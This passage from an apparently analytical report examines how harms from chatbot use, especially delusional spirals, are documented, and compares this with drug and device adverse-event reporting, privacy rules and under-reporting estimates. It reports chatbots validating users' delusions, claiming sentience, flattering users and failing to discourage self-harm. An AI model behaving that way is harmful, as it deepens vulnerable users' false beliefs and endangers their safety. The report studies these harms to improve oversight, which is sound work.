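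The screening removed 31% of the first-hand responses but only 10% of the second-hand ones. Perhaps people who have just been through a crisis write less than the relatives who watched it.

Two clinicians rated each account, and a third settled their disagreements. They found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts (55.1%), 50 of which also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Of all 185 accounts, 105 described isolation, 61 a relationship breakdown, 39 a hospital admission and 31 a job loss. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide, which a form limited to first-hand accounts could not have recorded.

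The raters agreed much better on events than on states of mind. Their initial agreement, corrected for chance in the same way, was perfect (1.00) for death by suicide and 0.74 for hospital admission, but 0.52 for both delusions and whether the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Short accounts often leave out how firmly the person held a belief or what the chatbot replied. If Ruth wrote only that she "got carried away" by the invoice numbers, two careful psychiatrists could reasonably disagree about her.

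First-hand and second-hand accounts differ so much that they could almost describe different problems:

| Feature coded as present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Previous psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Use of the chatbot for emotional support | 30.5% | 5.6% |
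| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |

The questions probably caused some of these gaps. The form for relatives and friends had a multiple-choice question about isolation and also listed it among the harms to tick. It had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 8.9% covers only people whose relatives or friends happened to mention one.

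It is hard for people to report their own loss of insight, which means being unable to recognise a belief as false or as a symptom of illness. In her third week, Ruth would have said she had made a discovery, while her sister could have said that Ruth was no longer open to argument. Morrin and colleagues also suggest that relatives may report the more severe cases. That may partly explain the differences, but hospital admissions were about equally common in both groups, so severity is unlikely to account for gaps as wide as the one for isolation.

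The gap is reversed for encouragement of harm. Twenty affected people described the chatbot doing this, but only one relative or friend did, probably because most relatives never read the conversation.

### Logs and recollections compared

A log is much better evidence of what the chatbot did than a first-hand account is. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 18 of the 19 logs, but only 28 of the 95 first-hand accounts mention such a claim. The two groups are not equivalent, since Moore and colleagues kept only logs with signs of delusion, and just under half of the first-hand accounts clearly described a delusion. Still, people leave out a great deal when they write a short account, and Morrin and colleagues caution that an event may well have happened even if the account doesn't mention it.

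People reporting harm may be especially likely to leave out the replies that could have helped. Only three of the 185 accounts say that the chatbot challenged the person's beliefs, but the logs contain protective replies, such as those discouraging self-harm. An investigator who has only the accounts could conclude that a safeguard never operated when it did operate and the user carried on, and these two failures need different repairs.

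Recollections are better evidence than logs of what happened to the person. Moore and colleagues had no formal diagnoses of their participants and little information about how they fared afterwards. A log can contain Ruth's statement that she has stopped her medication, but her sister can say when Ruth stopped sleeping and whether she went back to work. A short form from each of them, together with the log, would answer most of an investigator's questions.

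Checking one kind of evidence against another usually requires knowing who the person is. Journalists had investigated some of the cases in the logs and confirmed the events behind them. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026) reports interviews with nine users. Moore and colleagues write that interviews with many of their own participants supported what the logs showed.

Logs are also scarcer than form responses. Over roughly the same months, the form drew 237 responses, while the effort to collect logs produced 19 usable ones. These counts are not a fair test of willingness to share, because the two efforts reached different audiences and some people with a log were probably never asked for it. Exporting years of conversations is also more work than filling in a form.

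### Why neither series gives a rate or proves a cause

Researchers can't calculate how common these harms are from the case series, which don't show how many people used chatbots in a similar way or how many of them came to harm. ChatGPT appears in 68.1% of the written accounts, but that doesn't mean it is more dangerous than its competitors, since it is also the most widely used chatbot.

Companies are better placed to estimate a rate because they can search everyone's conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or about 560,000 out of 800 million, show possible signs of mania or psychosis. NPR could not verify the figure. It also does not measure harm from chatbots, because it counts people who show signs whatever the cause. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful events, and of borderline cases in which nobody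 reported harm, with independent researchers through secure repositories.

The two series also overlap in their source. Someone who filled in the Human Line Project's form may also have given it a chat log, and because names were removed, the two research teams could not easily tell. Similar findings in both series are therefore weaker confirmation than similar findings from unrelated groups would be.

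A log shows the order of events, which is necessary for a causal argument but not enough. Suppose Ruth's messages become stranger just after the chatbot starts to praise her discovery. The praise may have pushed her further, or she may have been falling ill already and writing at night because she couldn't sleep. The same doubt applies to the long conversations that followed romantic messages, since people already absorbed in a chat may be more likely to express love. Comparing these users with heavy users who stayed well would help, but neither study had such a group.

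The dates don't settle the question either. In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and introduced memory across chats that April, which fits the start of this period. But the Human Line Project's form opened in August, and people may be more likely to report recent harm. Morrin and colleagues also note that growing use of chatbots could explain the pattern.

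Researchers can, however, use logs to run experiments on the chatbot's side of the conversation. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the users and recorded how each model replied. GPT-5.4, a later model, showed delusion-related behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, against about 50% for GPT-4o. In another test, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. This is direct evidence that a long history can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how the changed replies would affect a person.

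The experiment also suggests that chat logs can leave out context that affected the chatbot's replies. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, it behaved less badly than the chatbot had in the original logs, where 86.2% of replies showed delusion-related behaviour. They expected some of this difference because they had selected harmful stretches. They also suspect that the original chatbot had instructions or memories from other chats that the logs did not preserve.

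### What happened to the logs afterwards

Moore and colleagues decided not to release the logs in full. Their paper includes short quotations and a summary of each participant's story. Some participants had already appeared in the press, so a reader who knows one of them might still recognise the case. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Relatives supplied some of the logs, presumably including that one, but nobody can know from their consent what the person who died would have wanted.

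The later experiment needed text that other researchers could use, so its main test uses excerpts of up to about 20 messages. After software removed identifiers from the candidate excerpts, eight people read them and removed any it had missed. The researchers thought they could not reliably de-identify longer excerpts, so they did not share them. Outsiders therefore cannot check the data behind the result about 350 earlier messages. *DelusionEval* is inconsistent about whether even the short excerpts are available. Its ethics statement says that researchers can get them under a data use agreement, but its list of limitations says that the evaluation data have not been released.

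### How the intermediary handled names and permissions

The Human Line Project passed the written accounts from the people who submitted them to the researchers. The King's College team received no contact information and agreed to use the responses only for a non-commercial academic study. It keeps the free text private, and anyone who wants the coded data needs approval from the organisation that controls them. Ruth's name would have stayed with a group she had chosen to approach, and the researchers could have asked her further questions only through that group.

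People who went through the support group had to trust that group first, but those who used Stanford's own survey sent their original logs straight to the university. The researchers removed the identifiers themselves, so these participants had to trust the research team with everything in the file.

Morrin and colleagues don't make it entirely clear what the group removed. They write in their abstract that it removed direct identifiers, but in their methods section that it removed all direct and indirect ones. The second description can't be literally true, because they report ages, regions and family relationships. Those details are harmless in a table of 185 people, but in a free-text account like Ruth's they could identify one person. Tests of de-identification software suggest it might miss them.

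It is also hard to tell what people agreed to when they submitted reports. The researchers describe the responses as an existing dataset that was not collected for research. The published form for relatives and friends has 13 fields, beginning with a name, but none for specifying which uses the person permits. The website may have explained the permitted uses elsewhere. Permission matters because the Human Line Project has several roles. Patriquin (2025) reports in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* that the group refers people to counsellors, lawyers, journalists and academics, and that its collaboration with the Tech Justice Law Project led to seven lawsuits against OpenAI. Brooks received one of Brisson's early questionnaires, became the group's first employee and is now a plaintiff.

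The group mixes learning with accountability, which Wei and Heim advise against. That mixture may also be part of its appeal, since someone in distress can find companionship, a lawyer and a researcher in one place. Ruth would still need a way to work with the researcher without involving the lawyer.

The group also has a view about the companies it collects evidence on. Brisson, who co-authored the study of written accounts, wants to force them to change by showing the harm their products cause. The King's College researchers coded and analysed the accounts independently, and the group received no fee. OpenAI funds unrelated research by two of the King's College authors, and it gave Moore and colleagues a gift and credits for using its models. None of this shows that anyone distorted the results, but a user deciding whom to trust with a report would want to know it.

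Neither study explains how the group's staff removed identifiers, which staff members read the originals, how long the group keeps them, or what it would do if a court asked for them. According to Patriquin, the group had about 15 employees and volunteers in November 2025, and its two leaders had funded it with $65,000 of their own savings.

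## How drug and device harm reports are collected, protected and published

The Human Line Project had to work out its own rules for names and permissions. Regulators of medicines and medical devices settled theirs decades ago and handle far more reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has processed about six million a year.

Suppose Ruth stopped taking her medication because it made her heart race, and she wants to report that side effect as well as the chatbot. Suppose also that a hospital infusion pump gives her sister too much painkiller, and her sister needs emergency treatment. The drug and pump reports would take different routes, and the public would see different parts of each.

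### What makes a drug report valid

A drug report counts as a valid case when it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse event. The International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators and companies, adopted this minimum in *Post-approval Safety Data Management* (2003).

"Identifiable" here means only that someone can verify that the person exists. One detail about the patient is enough, such as an age group, sex, initials, date of birth or hospital number, so "a woman in her forties" qualifies. "Several patients at the clinic" is too vague, because nobody can tell how many people that is or whether another report has already described them.

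The reporter doesn't always have to give a name either. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices*, a report can be valid even if the reporter refuses to leave contact details, as long as whoever took the report confirmed it with the reporter directly. For reports that arrive over the internet, an email address in a valid format can be enough, which is a weak test because anyone can create an email address in a minute.

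The four criteria separate checking that a case is real from telling the public whom it concerns. The recipient checks the case once, using whatever contact details the reporter gives, and later readers can rely on that check without knowing who the patient is. The AI incident repositories combine the two tasks, because they confirm an event by pointing to a public document about it.

Meeting the criteria proves very little about the drug. Ruth's heart might have raced because of coffee or anxiety. On its public dashboard, the FDA warns that nobody has medically confirmed the reports and that a report does not show that the drug caused the event.

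### Ruth's drug report in the United States

MedWatch is the FDA's programme for receiving reports. RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* lists Form 3500 for health professionals, Form 3500B for patients and consumers, and Form 3500A for companies and hospitals with a legal duty to report. Ruth would use the consumer form and describe in her own words what happened.

The professional form asks for the patient's initials or some other code instead of a full name. A doctor can use the code to find the patient if the FDA has questions, without revealing the patient's identity to the FDA. Ruth is both patient and reporter, so the FDA learns her name when she gives her contact details. Her form lets her decide whether the FDA may pass her name to the manufacturer.

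If she phoned the manufacturer instead, it would know her name from the start. When a company forwards a case to the FDA, US rules require it to replace the patient's name with a code but also to name the reporter, even when the reporter is the patient.

The FDA has stored these reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). According to the FDA's *The FAERS Public Dashboard and its Value to the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2018), anyone can open an individual case on the public dashboard and see about 60 fields, including demographic details, the drugs and the therapy. The dashboard leaves out Ruth's account in her own words because such narratives often contain confidential information.

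To read the narrative, an outsider has to find the case number and send a request under the Freedom of Information Act. FDA staff then remove anything that could identify Ruth or anyone else involved. According to the FDA's *Instructions for Requesting Individual Case Reports*, requesters should allow about 15 minutes of processing per report when estimating the fee. The FDA received almost two million drug reports in the year to mid-2018. At 15 minutes each, preparing them all for release would have taken about 500,000 hours, or 250 people working full time for a year.

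Ruth's manager could not get her report by giving the FDA her name. Under a rule reproduced by FindLaw, the agency refuses requests about a specific person or incident unless both the reporter and the patient consent in writing. He might still recognise her from the public fields if he already knew her age, the drug and roughly when she took it.

Withholding the narratives hinders research, because they contain facts that nobody entered in the coded fields. The FDA's *Natural Language Processing Oct 2025 Webinar* (2025) described software that searches narratives for missing details. The software more than doubled the number of reports with a known age, but 27% still lacked one because the age did not appear anywhere in the report.

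Drug reporting also allows for documents that are longer and more sensitive than the report itself. The eCFR, the online version of US federal regulations, defines "attachments" to a case report as related documents such as medical records and hospital discharge summaries. An AI incident database could treat transcripts the same way. Ruth's report would then be a short form, complete without the transcript, and the transcript would be an attachment with stricter rules about who may open it.

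### What the confidentiality rule protects

In the early 1990s the American Medical Association told the FDA that concerns about confidentiality discouraged many physicians from making voluntary reports, according to Medtech Insight. This was the association's opinion and not a measurement, but the FDA agreed that there was a problem. The agency had come to depend on voluntary reports. Its *Protecting the Identities of Reporters of Adverse Events and Patients* (1995) credits them with helping to get the antibiotic temafloxacin taken off the market and with prompting research into a dangerous interaction between the antihistamine terfenadine and two other drugs.

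The resulting rule, in the eCFR's *Personnel, medical, and similar files*, is still in force. Neither the FDA nor a manufacturer holding a voluntary report may disclose the reporter's name, address, institution or anything else that would identify the reporter, even in response to an order. The same protection covers anyone else associated with the event. If Ruth mentions in her drug report that her sister drove her to the doctor, the rule also protects her sister, even though nobody asked for her consent.

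There are three exceptions:

- The FDA or the manufacturer may disclose identities if both the reporter and the patient consent in writing.
- A court may order disclosure in a medical malpractice case between the reporter and the patient.
- Patients may obtain reports about themselves, with other people's identities removed.

The rule also overrides state and local laws that would allow wider disclosure. During the consultation, someone proposed letting the parties to a lawsuit see identifying details if they promised not to record them or contact anyone named. The FDA refused because it thought even this limited access would discourage reporting.

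The protection has gaps that matter to anyone who wants to copy it. It covers only identities, and once staff have removed those, the rest of a report becomes public on request. It also leaves out people and organisations that the law requires to report. The FDA declined requests in seven comments to include them because it assumed they would obey the law anyway. Above all, the rule applies only to drugs, biological products and medical devices, and it binds only the FDA and manufacturers. If Ruth sent her chatbot log to a university or the AIID, this rule would not protect her.

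The FDA asks people to delete patients' names from records before sending them, and makes a separate request if it later needs a name. An AI database could easily do the same without any new law. The device statute has a similar rule. According to OpenJurist's *Records and reports on devices*, the FDA may not require a patient's identity in device reports except to protect someone's medical welfare, to determine whether a device is safe or effective, or to verify a report.

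### Yellow Card and EudraVigilance

In Britain, Ruth would report to the Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The scheme began in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and opened to patients in 2005. The MHRA would know Ruth's identity, but it promises to keep reporters' identities confidential. The form asks patients whether the MHRA may contact their doctor for more information. A doctor who reports gives the patient's initials and a local reference number, much as on the US form.

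The MHRA publishes less about individual cases than the FDA does. Its public drug profiles give the number of reports of each reaction, with breakdowns by age and sex. The narratives stay with the MHRA's assessors, and researchers must apply for any data beyond the published figures.

Ruth could not report directly to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency's database. She would report to her national regulator or the manufacturer, which would check the case and forward it without her name. EU data protection law would still cover the case as long as the sender could link it back to her.

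The European Medicines Agency shows different readers different amounts of each case. Regulators can see everything in the database. Companies can read narratives about their own active substances when they need to investigate a possible safety problem. Academic researchers can apply for more fields than the public sees, but not the narratives, and must accept conditions on how they use the data. The public gets totals and a limited set of fields for each case. This is an example of controlled access working on a large scale, although it depends on the agency knowing who most of its readers are.

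### Her sister's device report

The hospital has a legal duty to report what happened to Ruth's sister. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not physicians' offices, to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical treatment to prevent such impairment or damage. Her sister's overdose probably qualifies, but Ruth's month of bad sleep would not, even if the chatbot were a medical device.

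The hospital reports a serious injury to the pump's manufacturer, which then reports it to the FDA. The hospital must report a death to both the manufacturer and the FDA. Ruth's sister can file a voluntary report through MedWatch. According to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, each source's report of an event gets a separate record, so one overdose could appear several times.

The public database for device reports, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), publishes the reports' narratives, unlike FAERS. FDA staff first replace personal or medical details with "(b)(6)" and trade secrets with "(b)(4)", which refer to the Freedom of Information Act exemptions that cover them. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* gives a patient's date of birth as an example of something the agency would remove.

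The published record can still include the patient's age, sex, weight, race and ethnicity, the date of the event and the reporter's state. The FDA removes the hospital's name, and under the rule in Chan Robles' *What information from the reports do we disclose to the public?* it may disclose it only to the manufacturer, to certain government bodies or in some enforcement cases. But a colleague who knew that Ruth's sister was in hospital on that date might recognise her from the other details.

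The FDA applies the same privacy rule to drug and device reports, yet it publishes the device narratives and withholds the drug ones. So the law does not settle whether a database should publish free text. Publication is manageable for MAUDE, the device database, partly because its narratives are short. The 2025 file holds about six million of them in roughly 3.2 gigabytes, or some 530 characters each. Manufacturers also write many of them, and their staff know which details to leave out. Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT run to more than a million words, over 10,000 times the length of a typical MAUDE narrative, and were not written for publication.

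MAUDE also shows that overly brief reports can hide important information. From 1997 to 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries instead of a separate report for each event. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026), which covers a new study in *The BMJ*, reports that the FDA then ended the programme but continued to allow summaries under exemptions it did not make public. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer chose a code meaning that no problem with the device or its use had been identified. In 38%, the code for the device problem was "insufficient information". Eleven percent wrongly stated that they covered only one event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

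Those figures point to a risk in publishing AI incidents only as broad categories. The categories protect Ruth well, but whoever chooses them can hide a failure without writing anything false, and readers can't notice without a narrative to compare them with. An AI database that publishes only categories would need someone independent to check them against the transcripts.

Under US rules, a device report is not an admission that the device caused harm, and the manufacturer may deny that it did. This may make companies more willing to put problems in writing. McGregor's account of why AI companies avoid keeping incident records suggests that they would welcome a similar clause, though it would not stop a plaintiff's lawyer from trying to obtain the report.

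### The FDA's new combined system

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to merge its reporting systems. AEMS replaced FAERS immediately and was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May. Replacing MAUDE seems to have taken longer. *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published on 15 July, still used MAUDE and described it as updated monthly.

The merger changes how people find reports, but Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's briefing for manufacturers, notes that the reporting requirements remain the same. AEMS offers charts and comparisons between products, and the firm expects it to hold device reports going back to 1986, whereas MAUDE has only the last ten years. The firm warns its clients that campaigners and plaintiffs' lawyers may do more of their own analysis.

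New reports of drug harm now appear in close to real time, instead of every quarter as they did in FAERS. This helps people looking for new dangers, but it leaves less time to catch a name that should have been removed. The FDA lists "AI-based redaction" among the system's tools without giving an error rate. Each 500-character narrative carries a small risk of a missed name, and there are millions of narratives. In a transcript like Ruth's, the software would have to redact hundreds of pages about the same few people without error, because one miss could identify her.

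### How investigators ask further questions

First reports are often incomplete, and drug and device regulators expect follow-up. MedWatch staff contact voluntary reporters only when they need more information. Drug companies must promptly investigate serious, unexpected reactions, and if they can't get more information, they must keep a record of how they tried. Device manufacturers must seek any information missing from a hospital's report. MAUDE marks each update, so readers can see how many follow-ups a case has had.

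The regulator can ask follow-up questions without learning the patient's name. If the FDA wants to know whether Ruth's sister had kidney disease, it sends the question to the manufacturer with the report number. The manufacturer asks the hospital, which finds Ruth's file and replies. Each of them knows only what it needs to pass the question on. An independent body that received chatbot reports could do the same by giving each report a number and keeping the contact details in a separate file. A researcher could then ask whether Ruth had used the app or the website, and the body would forward the question to her.

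The arrangement fails if nobody at the end of the chain can identify the patient, so an AI database that accepts fully anonymous reports would need another way to send reporters questions, such as a private page they can open with a code. The arrangement also fails if the reporter stops replying, which seems more likely when someone is recovering from a crisis.

When a patient reports harm, the European guideline advises companies to ask the patient's permission to contact a health professional who can confirm the event. Ruth's doctor could confirm that her pulse was high and that it fell when she stopped the tablets. The doctor could also confirm that she was unwell during the five weeks she used the chatbot, but not what it told her.

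### What patients add to professionals' reports

Some regulators once doubted that patients' reports would be useful, since patients rarely have test results and may blame the wrong drug. After the UK opened its Yellow Card scheme to patients, *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in the UK* (McLernon, Bond and colleagues, 2010) compared 5,180 reports from patients with 20,949 from health professionals over the same two years.

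Patients listed a median of three suspected reactions per report, compared with two for professionals. Deaths appeared in 2.6% of professionals' reports and 0.7% of patients' reports. This gap is expected, since patients who die cannot report and their relatives may not know that they can.

A larger evaluation of the same scheme, by Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011), found that patients described how a reaction had affected their lives in more detail than professionals did. Patients also reported different drugs and reactions, and their reports generated possible safety signals of their own. In the Netherlands, Rolfes, van Hunsel and colleagues (2017) judged the clinical information in patients' and professionals' reports to be of similar quality.

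These comparisons support taking patients' reports seriously, but they don't show that those reports are more accurate. The people who used Yellow Card in its early years had found a little-known option and were probably more motivated than most. None of the studies could establish the cause of every reaction, so they compare how much useful detail a report contains rather than how often the reporter was right.

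The case for hearing from users directly is stronger for chatbots than for drugs. A doctor usually prescribes a drug and may link a reaction to it before the patient does. Chatbot users often have nobody in that role. Ruth also has a word-for-word record of what the product did, which patients usually lack.

### What an AI database could take from these systems

Drug and device reports concern fixed products, and this is the feature AI reporting channels would find hardest to copy. A device report can include a model number, lot number and serial number, and the hospital can send the device back to the manufacturer for examination. Two tablets from the same batch are practically identical. An AI company can change a model without telling its users, and two people using the same chatbot on the same day may get different versions. By the time anyone investigates Ruth's report, the version she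 used may no longer be available.

| Feature | Drug and device reporting | Chatbot transcripts | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum case | A patient and reporter who exist, a product and an event | The recipient can confirm that a user exists without publishing a name | Yes |
| Names | Doctors and companies replace patients' names with codes before sending | Names appear throughout the conversation, and the user may not notice them all | Partly, because the form can use a code but the log needs separate work |
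| Length | Coded fields and a narrative of a few hundred characters | Up to a million words or more | The coded form does, but reviewing each full text by hand does not |
| Long documents | Medical records travel as attachments | The log can be an attachment to a short form | Yes |
| The product | A known drug, or a device with a lot and serial number | A model that can change without notice | Only if the report has exact times and the company keeps a history of versions |
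| Confirmation | A clinician can often confirm the event, and a manufacturer can test the device | A clinician may confirm the harm, but usually only the user and the company have the conversation | Partly |
| Follow-up | Questions pass through the company or hospital by case number | An independent body can pass questions to the user | Yes, unless the report is fully anonymous |
| Legal protection | A federal rule protects voluntary reporters and other people in the report | The rule does not cover general-purpose chatbots | No, it would need new law |

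## How much goes unreported, and why

Drug and device regulators receive millions of reports, but most of the reactions and faults that people experience never reach them. Under-reporting is the share of qualifying events missing from a reporting system, and nobody can measure it from the reports alone. Researchers have to find the events independently, for example by reading hospital records or questioning every patient on a drug, and then check which ones were reported. If they find 50 reactions and the regulator has reports of three, 94% went unreported.

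### Estimates from medicine and fraud

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, with the middle half of the results between 82% and 98%. Many of the unreported reactions were presumably mild, but the median was still 85% in the 19 studies of particular serious reactions.

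Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin blister and peel off, is hard to overlook. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes over six years, of which only 4%, or about 27, reached the national reporting programme. Someone must have diagnosed and recorded the others, since the researchers could count them. Reporting rates were higher for Australian hospitals' internal systems, which received reports of 43.7% of 222 severe allergic reactions to antimicrobial drugs.

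For GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986), congressional auditors asked staff at a representative sample of hospitals about problems with ten kinds of device and found that 99% of the problems had never reached the FDA. Staff had told someone outside the hospital about roughly half of them, usually the manufacturer or distributor, who could repair the device. They were especially likely to do so if it was under warranty. Just over half of the staff did not know that the FDA had a reporting system.

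The audit covered 1984, before manufacturers had a duty to report. More recently, the inspector general of the US health department traced harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 49% of 266 harm events were missing from the hospitals' own systems, and it was unclear whether another 16% had been recorded. TechTarget puts the equivalent figure from 2012 at 86%, so hospitals seem to have become better at recording harm.

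HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that staff often did not think of the uncaptured events as harm, because their hospitals defined harm narrowly. Hospitals had to report 15 of the 94 events they did capture to outside authorities, but they reported only five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

Most of these figures concern professionals, who have training and a workplace procedure for reporting. Fraud victims may resemble chatbot users more closely. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

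To make a similar estimate for chatbots, researchers would have to ask a large sample of users about harm and then look for those cases in the databases. They might not need anyone's name if they compared rates instead of individual cases. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of reactions per 10,000 daily doses in voluntary reports with the same rate in a study that actively looked for reactions. An AI version could use incidents per million conversations.

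### Why people don't report

*Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies. The percentages below are the lowest and highest shares of respondents who gave each reason.

| Reason | What patients said | What it might mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | 10 studies, 10.8% to 72.6% | She doesn't connect her breakdown with the chatbot, or has never heard of an incident database |
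| Not seeing the point | 6 studies, 14.7% to 35.6% | She assumes that the company already knows about the problem |
| Effort | 6 studies, 3.7% to 17.1% | She keeps putting off exporting five weeks of chats |
| Fear about privacy or consequences | Not among the reasons in the review | She worries that her manager will recognise her |

Patients also mentioned that the reaction had gone away, that reporting was their doctor's job, and that nobody had responded to an earlier report.

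The empty row for fear does not rule it out as a reason for not reporting. Several of the surveys offered a fixed list of answers, and none described the people who declined to take part, who may have included the most private. Costa and colleagues rated only six of the 13 studies as high quality. Reporting a racing heart also reveals less than sharing five weeks of conversation. Most importantly, a patient who has never heard of the reporting scheme has no reason to worry about what it does with her name. Fear could still stop many of the people who get as far as the form.

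Professionals do mention fear, though less often than other reasons for not reporting. Aung and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies that linked under-reporting to fear of litigation or investigation in 24% of cases, compared with 95% for ignorance of what to report. This seems to conflict with the 72% of physicians who said that legal protection would make them more likely to report. But people can welcome legal protection even if the lack of it wasn't what stopped them from reporting, and saying in a survey that they would report more doesn't commit them to doing so.

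Practical obstacles seem to matter most for people who have never filed a report. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* (Sandberg, Salminen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 132 health professionals, 50 of whom admitted to having left a suspected reaction unreported. Of the 12 in that group who had never filed any report, ten said it was unclear how to do it, compared with two of the 38 who had filed before. The most common reason overall for not reporting was that the reaction was already known. AI users who have read about chatbot delusions in the news might skip a report for the same reason.

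### What has raised reporting

Training health professionals increases their reporting of adverse drug reactions, at least for a while. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* pools five studies and finds that the odds of reporting were 4.74 times those in the control groups (95% confidence interval 2.46 to 9.12). Results varied so much between studies that this average is a poor forecast for any one programme. In *Educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, 38 primary care doctors filed 116 reports before training and 288 after, although seven doctors who had reported before training stopped afterwards.

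*Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* reports the largest effect. Researchers randomly chose one medical centre to receive posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders, and used two others as controls. The odds of a report were 74 times as high at the chosen centre as at the controls, with an interval from 21 to 260. Because only one centre received the programme, something else about that centre may explain part of the difference.

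The effect also faded as that study went on. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes a children's hospital where reports rose during a similar programme and declined once it stopped. Twelve months later the team was receiving none. A campaign to publicise an AI reporting channel would probably have to be permanent.

Legal duties to report have had mixed results. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) notes that only about a quarter of the device manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so in any given year, even though the law required it. Congress strengthened the law in 1990, and GAO found in 1997 that manufacturers had sent almost four times as many reports in 1991–94 as in 1987–90. It also found that the FDA did not systematically act on the reports, so they had not produced the early warnings that Congress wanted.

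Asking people directly may be the most promising approach for AI. *Medication Monitoring in a Nurse-Led Respiratory Outpatient Clinic* cites a clinical trial in which patients volunteered only 1.5% to 5.1% of their drug problems to a doctor, but reported 29% to 49% when given a questionnaire listing known side effects. A chatbot company or an independent body could ask a random sample of users similar questions. In her third week, Ruth would have answered "no" to a question about false beliefs but might have answered "yes" to one about losing sleep.

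It is uncertain how well any of this would carry over to chatbot users. Costa and colleagues cite a review of 28 studies of ways to increase drug reporting, and only one was aimed at patients.

### How much of the gap privacy could close

None of these programmes tested stronger privacy protection, so any estimate of its effect is rough. Suppose 1,000 people suffer harm and 60 report it. If fear alone stopped 5% of the other 940, perfect protection would bring in 47 more reports. The total would nearly double, to 107, but 89% of cases would still go unreported.

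If fear alone stopped a quarter of the people who don't report, removing that fear would raise reports to 295, and about 70% of cases would still be missing. A quarter is probably too high, because even in the 24% figure for professionals, fear is one reason among several. The share could be higher for people with transcripts as intimate as Ruth's, but we can't determine that from surveys of drug patients.

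Privacy protection is therefore likely to greatly increase the number of reports, even though it would close only a modest part of the gap. It should also change which cases are reported, since the people it persuades are those with the most to hide, and their logs may contain the most serious failures. Some of that gain would be lost if the protection made the form much longer, because effort also deters people.

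### Estimating the total from two channels

Active searches are expensive. If incidents arrive through two separate channels, the overlap between them provides a cheaper estimate of the total. Ecologists use this method to count fish in a lake, and epidemiologists, who call it capture-recapture, use it to count cases of a disease:

N = n1 × n2 / m

n1 and n2 are the numbers of incidents in the two channels, m is the number that appear in both, and N is the estimated total.

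Suppose a company receives reports of 100 incidents through its feedback button, an independent database receives 80, and 20 are in both. The company has 20 of the database's 80 incidents, or a quarter. If it also has a quarter of all incidents, the total is 400. The two channels together hold 160 different incidents (100 + 80 − 20), so 240 are missing from both.

The estimate depends heavily on staff recognising when two reports describe the same incident. If the reports are anonymous and staff spot only half of the overlap, m falls to 10 and the estimate doubles to 800, even though the number of incidents hasn't changed. If staff wrongly merge two users' similar stories, the estimate is too low. Missing names would also make it hard to measure the overlap between the two studies that drew on the Human Line Project.

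The formula also assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that an incident's presence in one does not affect its chance of being in the other. If the database forwards its reports to the company, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. The estimate is too high if people who have pressed the button feel they have done their part and don't contact the database, because this reduces the overlap. Both channels must also cover the same period and the same kinds of incident.

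Even channels that have no contact with each other can break this assumption, because some incidents are easier to report than others. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, 100 dramatic and 900 quiet, and each channel catches half of the dramatic ones and 5% of the quiet ones. Each channel then holds 95 incidents, and on average about 27 are in both, nearly all of them dramatic. The formula gives a total of about 330, a third of the true number.

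The AIID and the OECD monitor would be a poor pair because they probably draw on many of the same sources, according to Mengesha and colleagues. An estimate based on them would be closer to the number of newsworthy incidents than to the number of all incidents. A feedback button and a support group would overlap less, but neither would receive reports of failures that users never notice.

### Failures that users never notice

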